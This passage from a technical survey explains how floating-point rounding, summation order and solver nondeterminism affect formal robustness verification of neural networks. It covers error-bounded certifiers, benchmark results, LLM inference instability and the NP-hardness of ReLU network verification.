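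The program is about as accurate as single precision allows, even though its error is 64 times the size of the true margin. *Deterministic and probabilistic rounding error analysis of neural networks in floating-point arithmetic* (Beuzeville, Buttari and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard measure of a program's accuracy, the backward error. This is the smallest relative change to the weights and input that would make the exact network return the computed output. When the output error is large but the backward error is small, the large error comes from the problem's sensitivity rather than an inaccurate program. Here, changing the constant in x + 1 from 1 to 1 − 2⁻²⁴ reproduces the computed margin exactly, so the backward error is no larger than the rounding error of a single operation. The output error is large because the program obtains a tiny margin by subtracting numbers a billion times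 larger. In double precision, all four operations are exact at this input.

### Certificates that fail when the network runs

Jia and Rinard found violations of MIPVerify's guarantees on running networks, but both the verifier and the networks rounded, so their count combines two sources of error. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) separates them by attacking a certifier that computes in exact fractions. Murray had developed this certifier earlier with Tobler and Syeda, and it is formally proved correct for networks that run in real arithmetic.

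The certifier relies on a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that moving the input by a Euclidean distance d changes the margin by at most L·d. If the margin at an image exceeds L·ε, it stays positive everywhere within distance ε. The certifier bounds L using each layer's spectral norm, the most its weight matrix can stretch a vector. This usually overestimates L. For the small network it gives L = 2, although the exact margin is constant.

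This caution doesn't always leave enough slack to absorb the rounding in the running network. Murray searched near the decision boundaries of three image classifiers, trained on MNIST, Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. For each classifier, he collected 30 pairs of inputs in which the certifier guaranteed that the classification would stay the same within a certain distance of the first input, but the running network classified the second input differently even though it lay within that distance.

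These distances were between 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶ in single precision, while the models are normally certified for distances from 0.141 to 0.3. When Murray ran the same models in 16-bit arithmetic, the distances grew to between 4 × 10⁻⁴ and 9 × 10⁻³, and in double precision they shrank to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ or less. This is good evidence that rounding causes the failures, since an ordinary bug would be unlikely to produce distances that scale with the precision.

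He then looked for failures that might matter in practice, using unmodified test images, the normal distances and only pixel values that an 8-bit image can contain. He found none. The running network can break a guarantee only if the rounding errors at the two images together exceed both the slack in the check and the overestimate in L, and for these models the errors are far too small.

Somebody who controls the weights can make rounding errors large enough to invalidate certificates. Murray added a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and cancelled it in the output layer. The small network has the same structure but adds and subtracts only 1. But near one million, single-precision numbers are 1/16 apart. Biases don't affect the Lipschitz constant, so the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, and accuracy fell only from 98.40%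 to 98.33%. For 24 of the approved images, Murray found another image within the certified distance that the running network classified differently. Similar changes gave 204 such failures on Fashion MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10, or 7.9% of the certified CIFAR-10 images. The search can miss failures, so the true numbers may be higher.

### Adding an error bound

A larger Lipschitz constant wouldn't fix these certificates, because rounding can change the output by a fixed amount no matter how close two inputs are. On the small network, increasing x from 2⁻²⁴ to the next single-precision number changes the input by 2⁻⁴⁷ and the computed margin by 2⁻²⁴, about eight million times as much. Murray therefore keeps the real-number constant and separately bounds the difference between the running network and the exact one.

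The bound works forward through the layers. Let u = 2⁻²⁴ be the largest relative error of one single-precision operation, and let D be a bound on the error in a layer's input. The layer has n inputs, a weight matrix W and biases b, and r bounds the length of its exact input vector. Leaving out terms that are negligible in single precision, the error after the layer is at most

‖W‖·D + (n + 1)·u·‖|W|‖·r + u·‖b‖,

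where ‖·‖ is the spectral norm of a matrix or the length of a vector, and |W| is W with all its entries made positive. The first term is the old error, stretched by the weights. The other two are new rounding error from this layer's sums and biases, which grows with the size of the numbers that the layer handles. D starts at zero, because the program receives its input exactly.

At the output layer, a similar formula gives a bound E on the error in the margin. The certifier then requires

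m̂(x) − L·ε − E₀ − E₁ > 0,

where m̂(x) is the difference between the two scores that the program actually computes at the image x. Subtracting E₀, the error bound at x itself, gives a lower bound on the exact margin there. Subtracting L·ε extends this to every input within ε, and subtracting E₁, the error bound over that whole region, converts it back into a statement about the running network.

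The same idea applies to other verifiers. If a verifier proves that the exact margin is at least M throughout the input set, and the rounding error there is at most E, the running network's margin is at least M − E. On the small network, x + 1 and the subtraction of σ(x) can each introduce an error of up to 2⁻²⁴, so E is about 2⁻²³ and the method proves the property when γ exceeds E. The property holds for the running program whenever γ exceeds 2⁻²⁴, but the method fails to prove it for γ between 2⁻²⁴ and E because it allows for two worst-case errors that never occur together in the harmful direction.

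The guarantee also requires the program to follow the IEEE standard's default rounding and to use activation functions that don't round, which allows the ReLU but not the sigmoid or hyperbolic tangent. Nothing may overflow, which the certifier checks. The order of the additions doesn't matter. Common software can break these conditions. Murray found that TensorFlow replaces extremely small results with zero in single precision, so he ran his networks with simpler code and derived slightly larger error terms for software that behaves like TensorFlow. His theory doesn't cover operations that a chip fuses together, hardware-specific routines or reduced-precision accelerators, which excludes many real deployments. A proof assistant, Rocq, has checked the theory, but nobody has formally verified the roughly 2,000 lines of Python that issue the certificates.

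### What the error bound costs

Murray's certifier rejected every certificate he had shown to be false. It certified nothing at the normal distances on the three networks with inflated biases. The table gives the percentage of test inputs it certified on ordinary networks, all running in single precision. HIGGS is a particle-physics task, and the EMNIST networks recognise handwritten characters.

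| Network | Real-number check | With worst-case error bound | With measured errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
| HIGGS | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |

For the last column, Murray also ran each network in double precision. Comparing the two runs shows how large the rounding error at an image is, and the double-precision run gives the actual sizes of the numbers inside the network. These measurements can replace some of the worst-case estimates without weakening the guarantee, as long as the small error bound for the double-precision run is added.

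The loss is small except on CIFAR-10. The network's size doesn't explain that exception, because the 62-class EMNIST network has the same hidden layers and loses only about one percentage point. CIFAR-10 images have more pixels, and the longer input vectors increase the rounding error. The distance to certify, ε, is also less than half as large, which makes L·ε smaller relative to that error. On CIFAR-10 the average allowance for rounding error is slightly larger than the average L·ε, while on EMNIST the allowance is 8% of the average L·ε.

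Most of the lost CIFAR-10 certificates are probably true. Murray's search found no test image that broke a real-number certificate at the normal distance, and measuring the errors recovers about half of the loss. To allow for rounding errors that partly cancel, Beuzeville and colleagues give a probabilistic error bound that grows with √n instead of n, where n is the number of operations. For 3,072 operations, the number of inputs to the CIFAR-10 network, a bound that fails with probability below one in ten million is about nine times smaller than the worst-case one. However, it holds only if each rounding error averages zero whatever the earlier ones were. Ordinary rounding is deterministic and an adversary can choose the input, so the bound describes typical behaviour better than the worst case.

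The error bound also helps diagnose failures. If an image passes the real-number check but fails once the certifier subtracts the error terms, the cause is rounding error or an overly conservative bound on it. An image that fails both checks has too loose a Lipschitz constant or too small a margin, and more precise arithmetic wouldn't make it pass.

### Verifying the code

A verifier can avoid a separate error bound by analysing the program itself. NeuroCodeBench 2.0, 912 test problems from Manino and colleagues, presents each network, layer or function as a self-contained C file. The file lets the inputs take any single-precision values that meet a stated condition, runs the code, and calls an error function if the output violates the property being checked. The verifier must decide whether that call can happen.

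The problems consist of 450 safe programs and 462 unsafe ones. For functions of one input, the researchers established the answer by testing all single-precision values. This is feasible because there are only about a billion such values between 0 and 1, but a second input would raise the count to about a billion billion. They built other problems so that the answer was known in advance, for example by converting a logical formula already known to have a solution, or to have none, into a ReLU network.

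They took the remaining 331 problems from the neural network verification competition, where the verdicts apply to networks computed in real arithmetic. Replaying the competition's counterexamples in the C code confirmed 206 of the 208 unsafe verdicts, so the difference between the two functions seldom removed a violation. Rounding in the C code may have caused the two failures, but a solver's tolerance could also have produced false counterexamples. The researchers had to accept the safe verdicts without confirming them, even though a network that is safe in real arithmetic could be unsafe as C code. That possibility doesn't seem to have distorted the results, because no tool reported a violation on any of the supposedly safe problems.

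The 2024 competition versions of the eight tools had 900 seconds of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory per problem. On average, 11% of their verdicts were correct, 3% were incorrect and 86% were inconclusive.

| Tool | Correct | Incorrect | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 41% | 13% | 46% |
| ESBMC | 18% | 0% | 82% |
| Pinaka | 13% | 9% | 78% |
| PeSCo | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| CPAChecker | 4% | 0% | 96% |
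| UAutomizer | 4% | 1% | 95% |
| 2LS | 2% | 0% | 98% |
| DIVINE | 1% | 0% | 99% |

Nearly all the incorrect verdicts came within the first few seconds, while correct ones were spread more evenly over the 900 seconds. This fits the earlier explanation of CBMC's false alarms, that the tool models mathematical functions too loosely. Verdicts reached so quickly are probably not wrong because small errors accumulated over a long calculation.

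In an experiment that supports this, the researchers gave the tools the missing definitions of functions such as the exponential and cosine, as C code from the MUSL standard library. CBMC's incorrect verdicts fell from 121 to 25 and Pinaka's from 82 to 5, with little change in the number of correct ones. But the same code raised PeSCo's incorrect verdicts from 10 to 45 and CPAChecker's from none to 17.

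More than half of the inconclusive results were timeouts, though the tools labelled only 43% as timeouts, and these were mostly due to network size. The average tool solved 42% of the problems about single layers, but no more than 10% in any category of whole networks. ESBMC, which translates a program into formulas for an SMT solver, solved 16 of 108 problems on one family of networks. Ten of those 16 involved the smallest networks, whose layers are four neurons wide. On the wider networks, it found some violations but proved nothing safe. Newer versions of ESBMC haven't steadily improved. It gave 162 correct verdicts in 2024, 231 in 2025 along with ten false proofs, and 114 with no errors in 2026.

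### Error bounds compared with modelling each rounding

A third approach, between these two, keeps the network's mathematical description and adds an allowance for each rounded operation. *Sound Floating-Point Neural Network Verification with MILP* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) does this with a mixed-integer program. According to Murray, their tool, FMIPVerify, represents floating-point values by intervals of real numbers, and they evaluated it on networks about a tenth the size of his, using 7-by-7-pixel versions of MNIST and Fashion MNIST images.

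The small network shows what an encoding with intervals can achieve. A variable s for the rounded value of x + 1 gets the constraints

x + 1 − 2⁻²⁴ ≤ s ≤ x + 1 + 2⁻²⁴,

and a variable t for the rounded value of s − x gets the same allowance around s − x. The remaining operations then give a margin of at least γ − 2⁻²³, ignoring a much smaller error in the last addition. That is no better than adding the error bound at the end, because the constraints allow every real number in each interval, including values that rounding can't produce. The encoding can do better on larger networks, where it can use the actual range of each neuron instead of one worst case for a whole layer. It also puts heavy demands on the solver. An allowance of 2⁻²⁴ is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, far below the usual tolerance of 10⁻⁶, so a solver with default settings could violate the constraints by more than the rounding they describe.

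Rounding allowances for individual operations can also add up until a verifier certifies few images. Murray compared his certifier with ERAN, an older verifier that adds a rounding allowance to each product as it propagates linear bounds. As shipped, ERAN's single-precision mode certified almost nothing on four of the five image networks. Murray adapted it to do the analysis in double precision while allowing for single-precision rounding in the network. Of the correctly classified images that ERAN could certify in real arithmetic, this version kept 99.6% on MNIST but only 35% on Fashion MNIST, 7% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on the 47-class EMNIST network. His own certifier, which uses measured errors, kept 77% on CIFAR-10 and at least 98% on the other four. The comparison isn't exact, because ERAN certifies a somewhat smaller set of changes to each image and the adapted version leaves out some of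 the rounding. Both differences favour ERAN, so they don't explain its losses.

Of these methods, only modelling every rounding exactly finds the true threshold of γ = 2⁻²⁴ on the small network. It also makes counterexamples easy to check. If the program is deterministic, a user can run it on the reported input, and an output that satisfies the property shows that the tool was wrong. A counterexample for the real-number network may fail this test even if it is correct for the function the verifier analysed.

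For networks of practical size, an error bound currently works much better, at least in single precision. Murray's certifier takes 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop, after a calculation of up to a few minutes for each network, while the software verifiers have difficulty with networks of a few dozen neurons. In double precision, including the bound loses no certificates on his networks. In 16-bit arithmetic, the bound is so large that the certifier approves nothing, and ERAN does no better. Many chips run networks at that precision or lower, so the error bound isn't useful at the precisions where rounding is most likely to change the network's behaviour.

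## Nondeterminism in networks and verifiers

The calculations so far assume that a network always returns the same output for the same input, but many deployed networks don't. Verifiers can also vary between runs, proving a property on one and timing out on the next. If the network's output varies, the property may hold on one run and fail on another, so a proof has to cover every output the network could return. If only the verifier's result varies, the property is still either true or false, but some runs fail to determine which.

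### How the order of additions changes the output

Take the small network with γ = 2⁻³⁰ and x = 0. The program has four numbers to add: σ(x + 1) = 1, −σ(x) = 0, −1 and γ. In single precision, two ways of adding them give different answers:

((1 − 0) − 1) + γ = 2⁻³⁰

((γ + 1) − 0) − 1 = 0

In the second, γ + 1 rounds to 1, as it did earlier with γ = 10⁻⁸. The property μ(x) > 0 therefore holds under the first order but fails under the second. Of the 15 ways to add the four numbers in pairs, 5 give 2⁻³⁰ and 10 give 0. In double precision, all 15 give 2⁻³⁰.

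Programmers rarely choose the order of additions. In some routines for graphics processors, each group of threads adds its part of a sum to a shared total as soon as it finishes (an "atomic addition"), so the order can change between runs. Other routines combine the parts in a fixed order, but the number of parts depends on the chip, the library and the shape of the matrices. That shape includes the batch size (the number of inputs the network processes together). On a shared server, an image's score can therefore depend on what other users sent at the same time.

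*TAO* (2025), a protocol for checking that someone else ran a network correctly, lists scheduling as a cause of nondeterminism in addition to summation order. It also lists fusing several operations into one, which changes where the program rounds.

### Verifying a set of outputs

*Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders* (2026) defines a reduction order as a rule that fixes, for every n, how to add n numbers. Under a given rule, each neuron multiplies its inputs by their weights, rounds the products, adds them in the prescribed order and then adds the bias. Fixing the rule makes the network an ordinary function, though a different one for each rule.

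A deployment may allow many orders, so Szász and colleagues define the running network as a set of possible outputs for each input. They call a verifier practically sound if its bounds contain the whole set, and theoretically sound if its bounds contain the exact output. For the small network at x = 0, the set in single precision is {0, 2⁻³⁰}, so the property fails even though some runs satisfy it.

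Outward rounding gives practical soundness only when the verifier and the network use the same precision and perform operations in the same order. At each step, the network's result then lies between the exact result rounded down and the exact result rounded up, and the verifier's interval contains both. Szász and colleagues prove in two propositions that interval bounds computed in one order need not contain the output computed in another. Slides by Szász (2026), *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks*, give the example of adding 2⁵³, 1 and 1 in double precision, where the gap between numbers just above 2⁵³ is 2.

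| Order | Interval bounds | Program's result |
|---|---|---|
| (2⁵³ + 1) + 1 | 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ + 4 | 2⁵³ |
| (1 + 1) + 2⁵³ | exactly 2⁵³ + 2 | 2⁵³ + 2 |

Both additions in the second order are exact, so the verifier's interval shrinks to the single correct value. But that interval doesn't contain 2⁵³, which the program returns if it uses the first order. A verifier that uses the second order could therefore prove that the sum exceeds 2⁵³ + 1, which is true in real-number arithmetic but false for the program when it adds in the first order.

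A verifier can't try every order of addition, since there are more than 34 million ways to add ten numbers two at a time. When Szász and colleagues tested ten verifier configurations, none was sound for every deployment. They chose networks that would provoke failures, so the experiment doesn't show how often verification fails on ordinary networks.

In slides from February 2026, Szász announced two verifiers that do account for the order of additions, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic. Szász described the work as in preparation for publication, and no paper on it seems to have appeared since. Until one does, outsiders can't judge how tight the bounds are or how long they take to compute.

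Murray's error bound already holds for every order of addition. On the small network, no partial sum is larger than about 4, so each of the three additions has an error of at most about 4 · 2⁻²⁴. Rounding x + 1 adds another 2⁻²⁴, for a total of 13 · 2⁻²⁴, or about 8 × 10⁻⁷. A γ larger than this total proves the property whatever order the program uses. The required margin is about six and a half times the 2⁻²³ needed when the order was known. In single precision, that is acceptable if margins are around 0.01.

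Another option is to find out which order the program uses and verify only that one. *TAO* mentions a tool, FPRev, that works out the order from the behaviour of a library and its hardware. A proof for that order is valid only while the software and hardware stay the same, and this approach doesn't help with atomic additions, whose order isn't fixed. The verification competition avoids part of the problem by fixing one reference runtime.

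### Measurements on language models

Language models are far too large for the verifiers discussed here, but they provide some of the best measurements of how much numerical differences matter in practice. In *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference*, Zhu, Thai and colleagues (2026) ran five models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on 4,500 medical, legal and financial questions. They used three graphics processors (NVIDIA's A100 and H100 and AMD's MI300X) and set the temperature to zero, so that a model always chooses its most probable next word. For each number format, they counted how many answers differed from the same model's answers in 32-bit arithmetic on the H100. The table gives the range across the five models, with each model's result averaged over the three processors.

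| Format | Stored significand bits | Changed answers |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 7 | 8.0% to 16.5% |
| FP16 | 10 | 3.8% to 6.0% |
| FP32 | 23 | 0.00% to 0.01% |
| HEAL | mixed | 0.06% to 0.10% |

HEAL is their own method, which keeps extra digits in the parts of the calculation where losing them does most harm.

The two 16-bit rows mostly measure rounding error rather than nondeterminism, because Zhu and colleagues compared each answer with a more precise reference instead of a second run in the same format. A 16-bit model that gave exactly the same answers every time could still have a rate of 10%. The 32-bit row is a better test of whether changing the machine changes the answer, because its precision matches the reference. At most about two of each model's 13,500 answers changed. This slightly understates the effect, since one of the three machines is the H100 that produced the reference.

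Zhu and colleagues also looked for where the errors arise. In matrix multiplication, the processors take 16-bit inputs, add the products in 32 bits, and round the result back to 16 bits only when they store it. The researchers reran each routine with 16-bit inputs and outputs but full 32-bit arithmetic in between. The error was almost the same for nearly every routine except attention, so most of it comes from rounding the values passed between routines.

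Their conclusion that differences between machines are entirely a boundary problem goes too far. If two machines round identical numbers in the same way, they get identical results, so something must differ before the rounding. More likely, a different order of additions, or another difference between routines, creates a tiny discrepancy that rounding then magnifies. Suppose one machine's sum is 1 + 2⁻⁸ and another's is the next single-precision number, 1 + 2⁻⁸ + 2⁻²³. BF16 numbers just above 1 are 2⁻⁷ apart, so the first sum is exactly halfway between two of them. It rounds down to 1, while the second rounds up to 1 + 2⁻⁷. The difference is now 65,536 times as large. If so, either using the same order or storing more digits would help, and the near-perfect 32-bit results show that storing more digits can be enough on its own.

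An answer changes only when the accumulated error is larger than the gap between the model's two most probable next words, much as a classification changes only when rounding error exceeds the margin. Consistent with this, when Zhu and colleagues varied the number of digits kept at each boundary, answers rarely changed below a certain error and often changed above it. Many of the changes that remained at high precision were on questions where the model's answer was already unstable.

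Accuracy scores barely reflect these changes. On a medical test of 1,273 questions, one compressed version of the model Qwen3-8B changed 9.4% of its answers compared with its own 32-bit run, but its accuracy fell only from 76.4% to 75.8% because some changes corrected wrong answers. Full 32-bit arithmetic removes nearly all the changes, but models take 4 to 13 times as long to produce each word as in BF16. With HEAL, they take 70% to 120% longer than in BF16.

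### Repeatable results can still be wrong

Fixing the order of additions removes nondeterminism but not rounding error. The program in the previous section always added γ last, so it would return the same negative margin at x = 2⁻²⁴ on every run.

How strictly a program must fix the order of its additions depends on which runs should agree. *CertiSum* (2026), which covers training networks with very few bits per number, notes that a repeatable order is enough to make two runs on one machine agree. To get the same result however the work is divided among processors, the order must not depend on that division. *Numerical Reproducibility and Parallel Computations* (2013) describes the same remedy for parallel programs in general, fixing the tree that determines which partial sums the program combines.

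Getting the same result on different types of hardware is harder, and *CertiSum* does it through exact accumulation. The processor keeps a running total with enough digits to avoid rounding until the end, when it rounds once. The exact total doesn't depend on the order of addition, so the rounded result doesn't either.

Exact accumulation makes each sum as accurate as the format allows, but it doesn't make the network exact. The small network now returns 2⁻³⁰ at x = 0 in every summation order. At x = 2⁻²⁴, however, the first neuron still rounds x + 1 to 1 before passing it on. The exact total of the remaining terms is 1 − 2⁻²⁴ − 1 + 2⁻³⁰, which is negative, so the property still fails. Networks that compute entirely in integers, covered in a later section, avoid the ordering problem because integer addition is associative as long as nothing overflows.

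### Verdicts that change between runs

A branch-and-bound verifier repeatedly chooses which neuron or input to split next. When several candidates score equally well, it may pick one at random or take the first in its list. A different choice near the start changes all the subproblems below it, so one run may need a thousand subproblems and another a million. Parallel search adds variation because a result from one thread can let the others skip work, and the timing of that result depends on how the operating system schedules the threads.

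Under a time limit, these differences in speed can change the verdict. This can happen even when two runs perform the same search, because a busier machine completes less of it before the deadline. Limiting the number of subproblems instead of the time would remove this last effect, but not the others.

Most of the measurements come from general mixed-integer problems. *Assessing the Effectiveness of (Parallel) Branch-and-bound Algorithms* (2021) gives an example in which the solver SCIP took 22, 27, 31, 56 and 100 seconds on one problem when only the order of the constraints changed. With a one-minute limit, four runs would count as solved and one as a timeout. The variation comes from details of the input that make no mathematical difference. Such a solver can still be fully deterministic, meaning that it would repeat the same search if given the constraints in the same order.

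Adegbindin, Dietrich and colleagues measured this on a much larger scale in *When Solvers Get Moody* (2026). They ran SCIP 100 times on each of 1,009 problems from a standard library, with a four-hour limit, changing only the random seed and the order of variables and constraints. Each run used a single thread on identical virtual machines, which rules out parallel search as the cause. Many problems behaved almost identically on every run, but some varied enormously. On one, most runs finished in well under a minute while 11 reached the four-hour limit, and the number of subproblems ranged from 2,837 to 3,794,640. On another, which nobody had solved before, only 2 of the 100 runs succeeded, one after about two minutes and the other after almost three hours, so anyone who ran it once would almost certainly have recorded it as too hard.

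Rounding can cause such variation without making any bound wrong. If two candidates for splitting have nearly equal scores, a difference in the last digit can change which one the verifier chooses. Adegbindin and colleagues recount an earlier case in which the solver CPLEX took 0.41 seconds on a Linux system and 41.39 seconds on an AIX system with identical settings. They list ties between candidates, floating-point arithmetic and solver tolerances among the likely reasons for such differences. A rounding difference can therefore cause a timeout that looks like combinatorial difficulty but may disappear with a new seed.

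Trying several seeds helps on a minority of problems. *To Race or Not to Race?* (Adegbindin, Dietrich and Pender, 2026) used 101,615 SCIP runs, apparently mostly the same ones, to estimate how often at least one of four seeds would finish within four hours. Going from one seed to four raised the chance of a proof from 43.0% to 45.7% overall, and from 47.5% to 70.7% on the 113 problems that some runs solved and others didn't. If those 113 problems had all had the same chance of being solved with any one seed, four independent tries would have succeeded about 92% of the time, so many of the problems must be nearly always solved or nearly always missed.

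When a few runs are extremely slow, running two seeds at once can save processor time. Let X₁ and X₂ be the running times of two independent runs, each with mean m. The faster run takes m(1 − G) on average, where G is the average of |X₁ − X₂| divided by 2m. If G is greater than 1/2, running both and stopping when either finishes uses less total processor time on average than a single run. Suppose 89 of 100 runs take one minute and 11 take four hours, roughly as in the example above. Then m is about 27 minutes and G is about 0.86, so the faster run takes about 4 minutes on average and the pair uses about 8.

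The same researchers then ran a live experiment that shows the effect of clock time. On 130 problems with a two-hour limit, SCIP solved 73 with one seed and also 73 with four seeds started together. A third strategy, which started with one seed and added the other three only if an early sign suggested they would help, solved 77. All three strategies used the same seeds. If each search had run at its normal speed, starting all four immediately would have solved everything the delayed strategy solved. It failed on at least four of those problems, so something other than the seeds must have changed the outcome. Competition for memory between the four processes is a plausible reason, but the experiment doesn't isolate it.

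These problems aren't neural network instances, and the rates may not carry over. There is much less direct evidence on network verifiers. *SoundnessBench* includes a test of α,β-CROWN with five random seeds on two small image models. On one model, the tool found counterexamples for 55.6% to 66.7% of certain instances, depending on the seed, a difference of one instance in nine. With every seed, it timed out on all of that model's ordinary instances. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports that the 2025 verification competition found different results for the same verification on different hardware, and attributes them to floating-point errors. That paper's own experiments vary the training seed, which produces a different network each time, so they don't measure variation in the verifier.

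A change from "proved" to a timeout is not a contradiction, since the property may well be true. But if the verdict changes from "proved" to "violated" on the same real-number network, at least one verdict is wrong. Changing the order of additions can expose such an error, but it can't create one in a correctly programmed verifier that rounds outward. In the example with 2⁵³, the intervals for both orders contain the exact sum, but only the narrower interval proves that the sum exceeds 2⁵³ + 1.

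Errors that recur on every run are probably not caused by nondeterminism. On the other model in the *SoundnessBench* test, one configuration of α,β-CROWN reported "proved" for all the instances that contained hidden counterexamples, with all five seeds. A second configuration reported "proved" for 75% of them and timed out on the rest, with every seed. An unlucky random choice can't explain such consistent false proofs, so the cause must be a bug or a repeatable numerical error.

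## Combinatorial difficulty

A verifier can compute every bound correctly and repeat the same search on every run, yet still not finish because the number of cases to examine grows too fast. Network size is a poor predictor of when this will happen. Some searches that seem infeasible in theory finish within seconds, but a verifier would need thousands of years to prove certain trivially true properties.

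### Counting activation patterns

An activation pattern is a choice of sign for every ReLU's input. Fixing the pattern makes the network linear, so a verifier can check each pattern with one linear program. As *Learning to Split* (2025) notes, a network with N ReLUs has up to 2^N patterns. If only k neurons are unstable, the limit falls to 2^k. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018) therefore trains networks to have fewer unstable neurons. By its reasoning, a network with 1,000 ReLUs, 100 of them unstable, is probably much easier to verify than one with 200 ReLUs that are all unstable.

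Even 2^k is usually a large overestimate, because the neurons share their inputs and many combinations of signs can't occur. Take one layer of k unstable neurons and a single input x. Each neuron changes sign at one value of x, and k values divide the range into k + 1 intervals, so at most k + 1 patterns occur. With d inputs, each neuron changes sign across a flat surface, and k surfaces divide the input set into at most

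C(k, 0) + C(k, 1) + … + C(k, d)

regions, where C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i neurons out of k. For 100 neurons and 5 inputs, the limit is about 79 million, while 2^100 is about 10³⁰. Deeper networks can have more regions than this formula allows, but their neurons still can't change sign independently of one another.

A verifier can also skip most of the patterns that do occur. If it has fixed the signs of j neurons and the bound on the margin is positive, it has settled up to 2^(k−j) patterns. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) records the search trees that α,β-CROWN produced on five image classifiers. The listed tree sizes, apparently averages, range from 163 to 2,535 subproblems. A binary tree with 2,535 subproblems has 1,268 leaves, not many more than the 1,024 patterns that ten unstable neurons allow.

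### NP-completeness

Katz and colleagues argued in their 2017 paper introducing the verifier Reluplex that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has evidence whose length and checking time grow no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem. For verification, the question is whether any input violates the property, and the natural evidence is a counterexample. An NP-complete problem is also at least as hard as every other problem in NP, so a polynomial-time method for it would provide one for all of them. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

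The claim was right, but both halves of the proof had gaps. Katz and colleagues proposed guessing an input, running the network on it and checking the output, but they did not show that a violated property always has a counterexample with a manageable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange pointed out this gap in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) and repaired it by using the activation pattern as the evidence. Once the pattern is given, the check only requires solving a linear program, which takes polynomial time. The expanded version, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), explains that a counterexample of polynomial length does exist, because a linear program with rational coefficients that has a solution also has one of polynomial length. That counterexample may still need far more than the 53 binary digits of double precision, so the theorem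 doesn't guarantee that a floating-point verifier can represent it.

Verification is at least as hard as deciding whether a logical formula has a solution. To prove this, Katz and colleagues translated formulas into networks, using real numbers near 0 and 1 for "false" and "true", but some inputs met the network's conditions without corresponding to a solution of the formula. Sälzer and Lange fixed the translation and showed that verification remains NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and also for networks whose weights and biases all come from a set of one negative value, zero and one positive value.

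They also find that verification takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, because the verifier has to solve only a fixed number of linear programs. The region count above implies that verification also takes polynomial time for networks with one hidden layer and a fixed number of inputs.

The theorem concerns the worst case over all networks as they grow. It doesn't say that any particular instance is hard, and the networks that people want to verify may look nothing like the worst case. A timeout therefore needs some explanation beyond "the problem is NP-complete". (Quantized networks, which compute with low-precision integers, can have a worse worst case, PSPACE-hardness, as a later section explains.)

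### From a logical formula to a network

The verification competition's SAT ReLU benchmark, which Edoardo Manino proposed, puts the hardness proof into practice with 100 networks built from random 3-SAT formulas. A 3-SAT formula has v variables, each true or false, and c clauses, each joining three variables or their negations with "or". The formula is satisfiable if some assignment makes every clause true. Half of the benchmark's formulas are satisfiable, v ranges from 2 to 100, and c lies between v and 5v.

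As Ladner and colleagues describe it, each network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, a hidden layer of c + 2v ReLUs, and two outputs. A counterexample must give y₁ ≥ 1, meaning that the formula is true, and y₂ ≤ 0, meaning that every input is exactly 0 or 1. The description leaves out the weights, but it is easy to find some that fit. Take the formula

(x₁ or x₂ or x₃) and (not x₁ or not x₂ or x₃).

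Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, so that "not x" is 1 − x. A clause is false only if its three terms add up to 0, and one ReLU can detect this. For the first clause, σ(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃) is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The same construction for the second clause simplifies to σ(x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − 1). The first output is then

y₁ = 1 − σ(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃) − σ(x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − 1),

which is 1 minus the number of false clauses. The second output uses two ReLUs for each variable:

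y₂ = Σᵢ [1/2 − σ(1/2 − xᵢ) − σ(xᵢ − 1/2)].

Each bracket is the distance from xᵢ to the nearer of 0 and 1, so y₂ is zero only if every input is 0 or 1. The network has 3 inputs and 2 + 2 · 3 = 8 ReLUs. At (1, 0, 0) it returns y₁ = 1 and y₂ = 0, so this input is a counterexample. The correct verdict is therefore "violated", and the formula is satisfiable. At (0, 0, 0) the first clause is false and y₁ = 0. Six of the eight assignments satisfy the formula.

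Eight ReLUs allow 256 activation patterns, but only 16 occur if we ignore network inputs that make some ReLU's input exactly zero. One reason is that the two ReLUs for a variable are never both active.

Without y₂, the network would be useless as a test for satisfiability. Setting every input to 1/2 makes each clause's terms add up to 3/2, which is more than enough to give y₁ = 1 for every 3-SAT formula, satisfiable or not. A linear relaxation loses the information that rules this input out. For xᵢ between 0 and 1, the linear upper bounds on the variable's two ReLUs are (1 − xᵢ)/2 and xᵢ/2. They add up to 1/2, so the relaxed lower bound on the bracket is 0 throughout this range.

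Splitting on either ReLU restores the information, because both ReLUs become linear on each side of xᵢ = 1/2 and the condition y₂ ≤ 0 then forces xᵢ to 0 on one side and 1 on the other. The verifier in effect tries "false" and then "true" for each variable, and in the worst case it has to try all 2^v assignments.

A verifier seldom has to check every assignment. A problem with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ assignments, but once the values of a few variables make some clause false, the verifier can discard every assignment with those values. In the 2026 competition, four tools settled all 100 instances, with a time limit averaging about 100 seconds per instance.

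SuperSimple never splits, so with weights like these it should not be able to prove anything on this benchmark, yet it scored 31 correct proofs. It also received 14 penalties, which the competition gives for wrong verdicts and invalid counterexamples. Rounding may explain these results. The relaxed bound on y₂ is exactly zero in the construction above, so an error in the last digit could make it positive and turn "unknown" into "proved", whether or not the formula is satisfiable. Testing this would require the benchmark's actual weights and SuperSimple's bounds on each instance.

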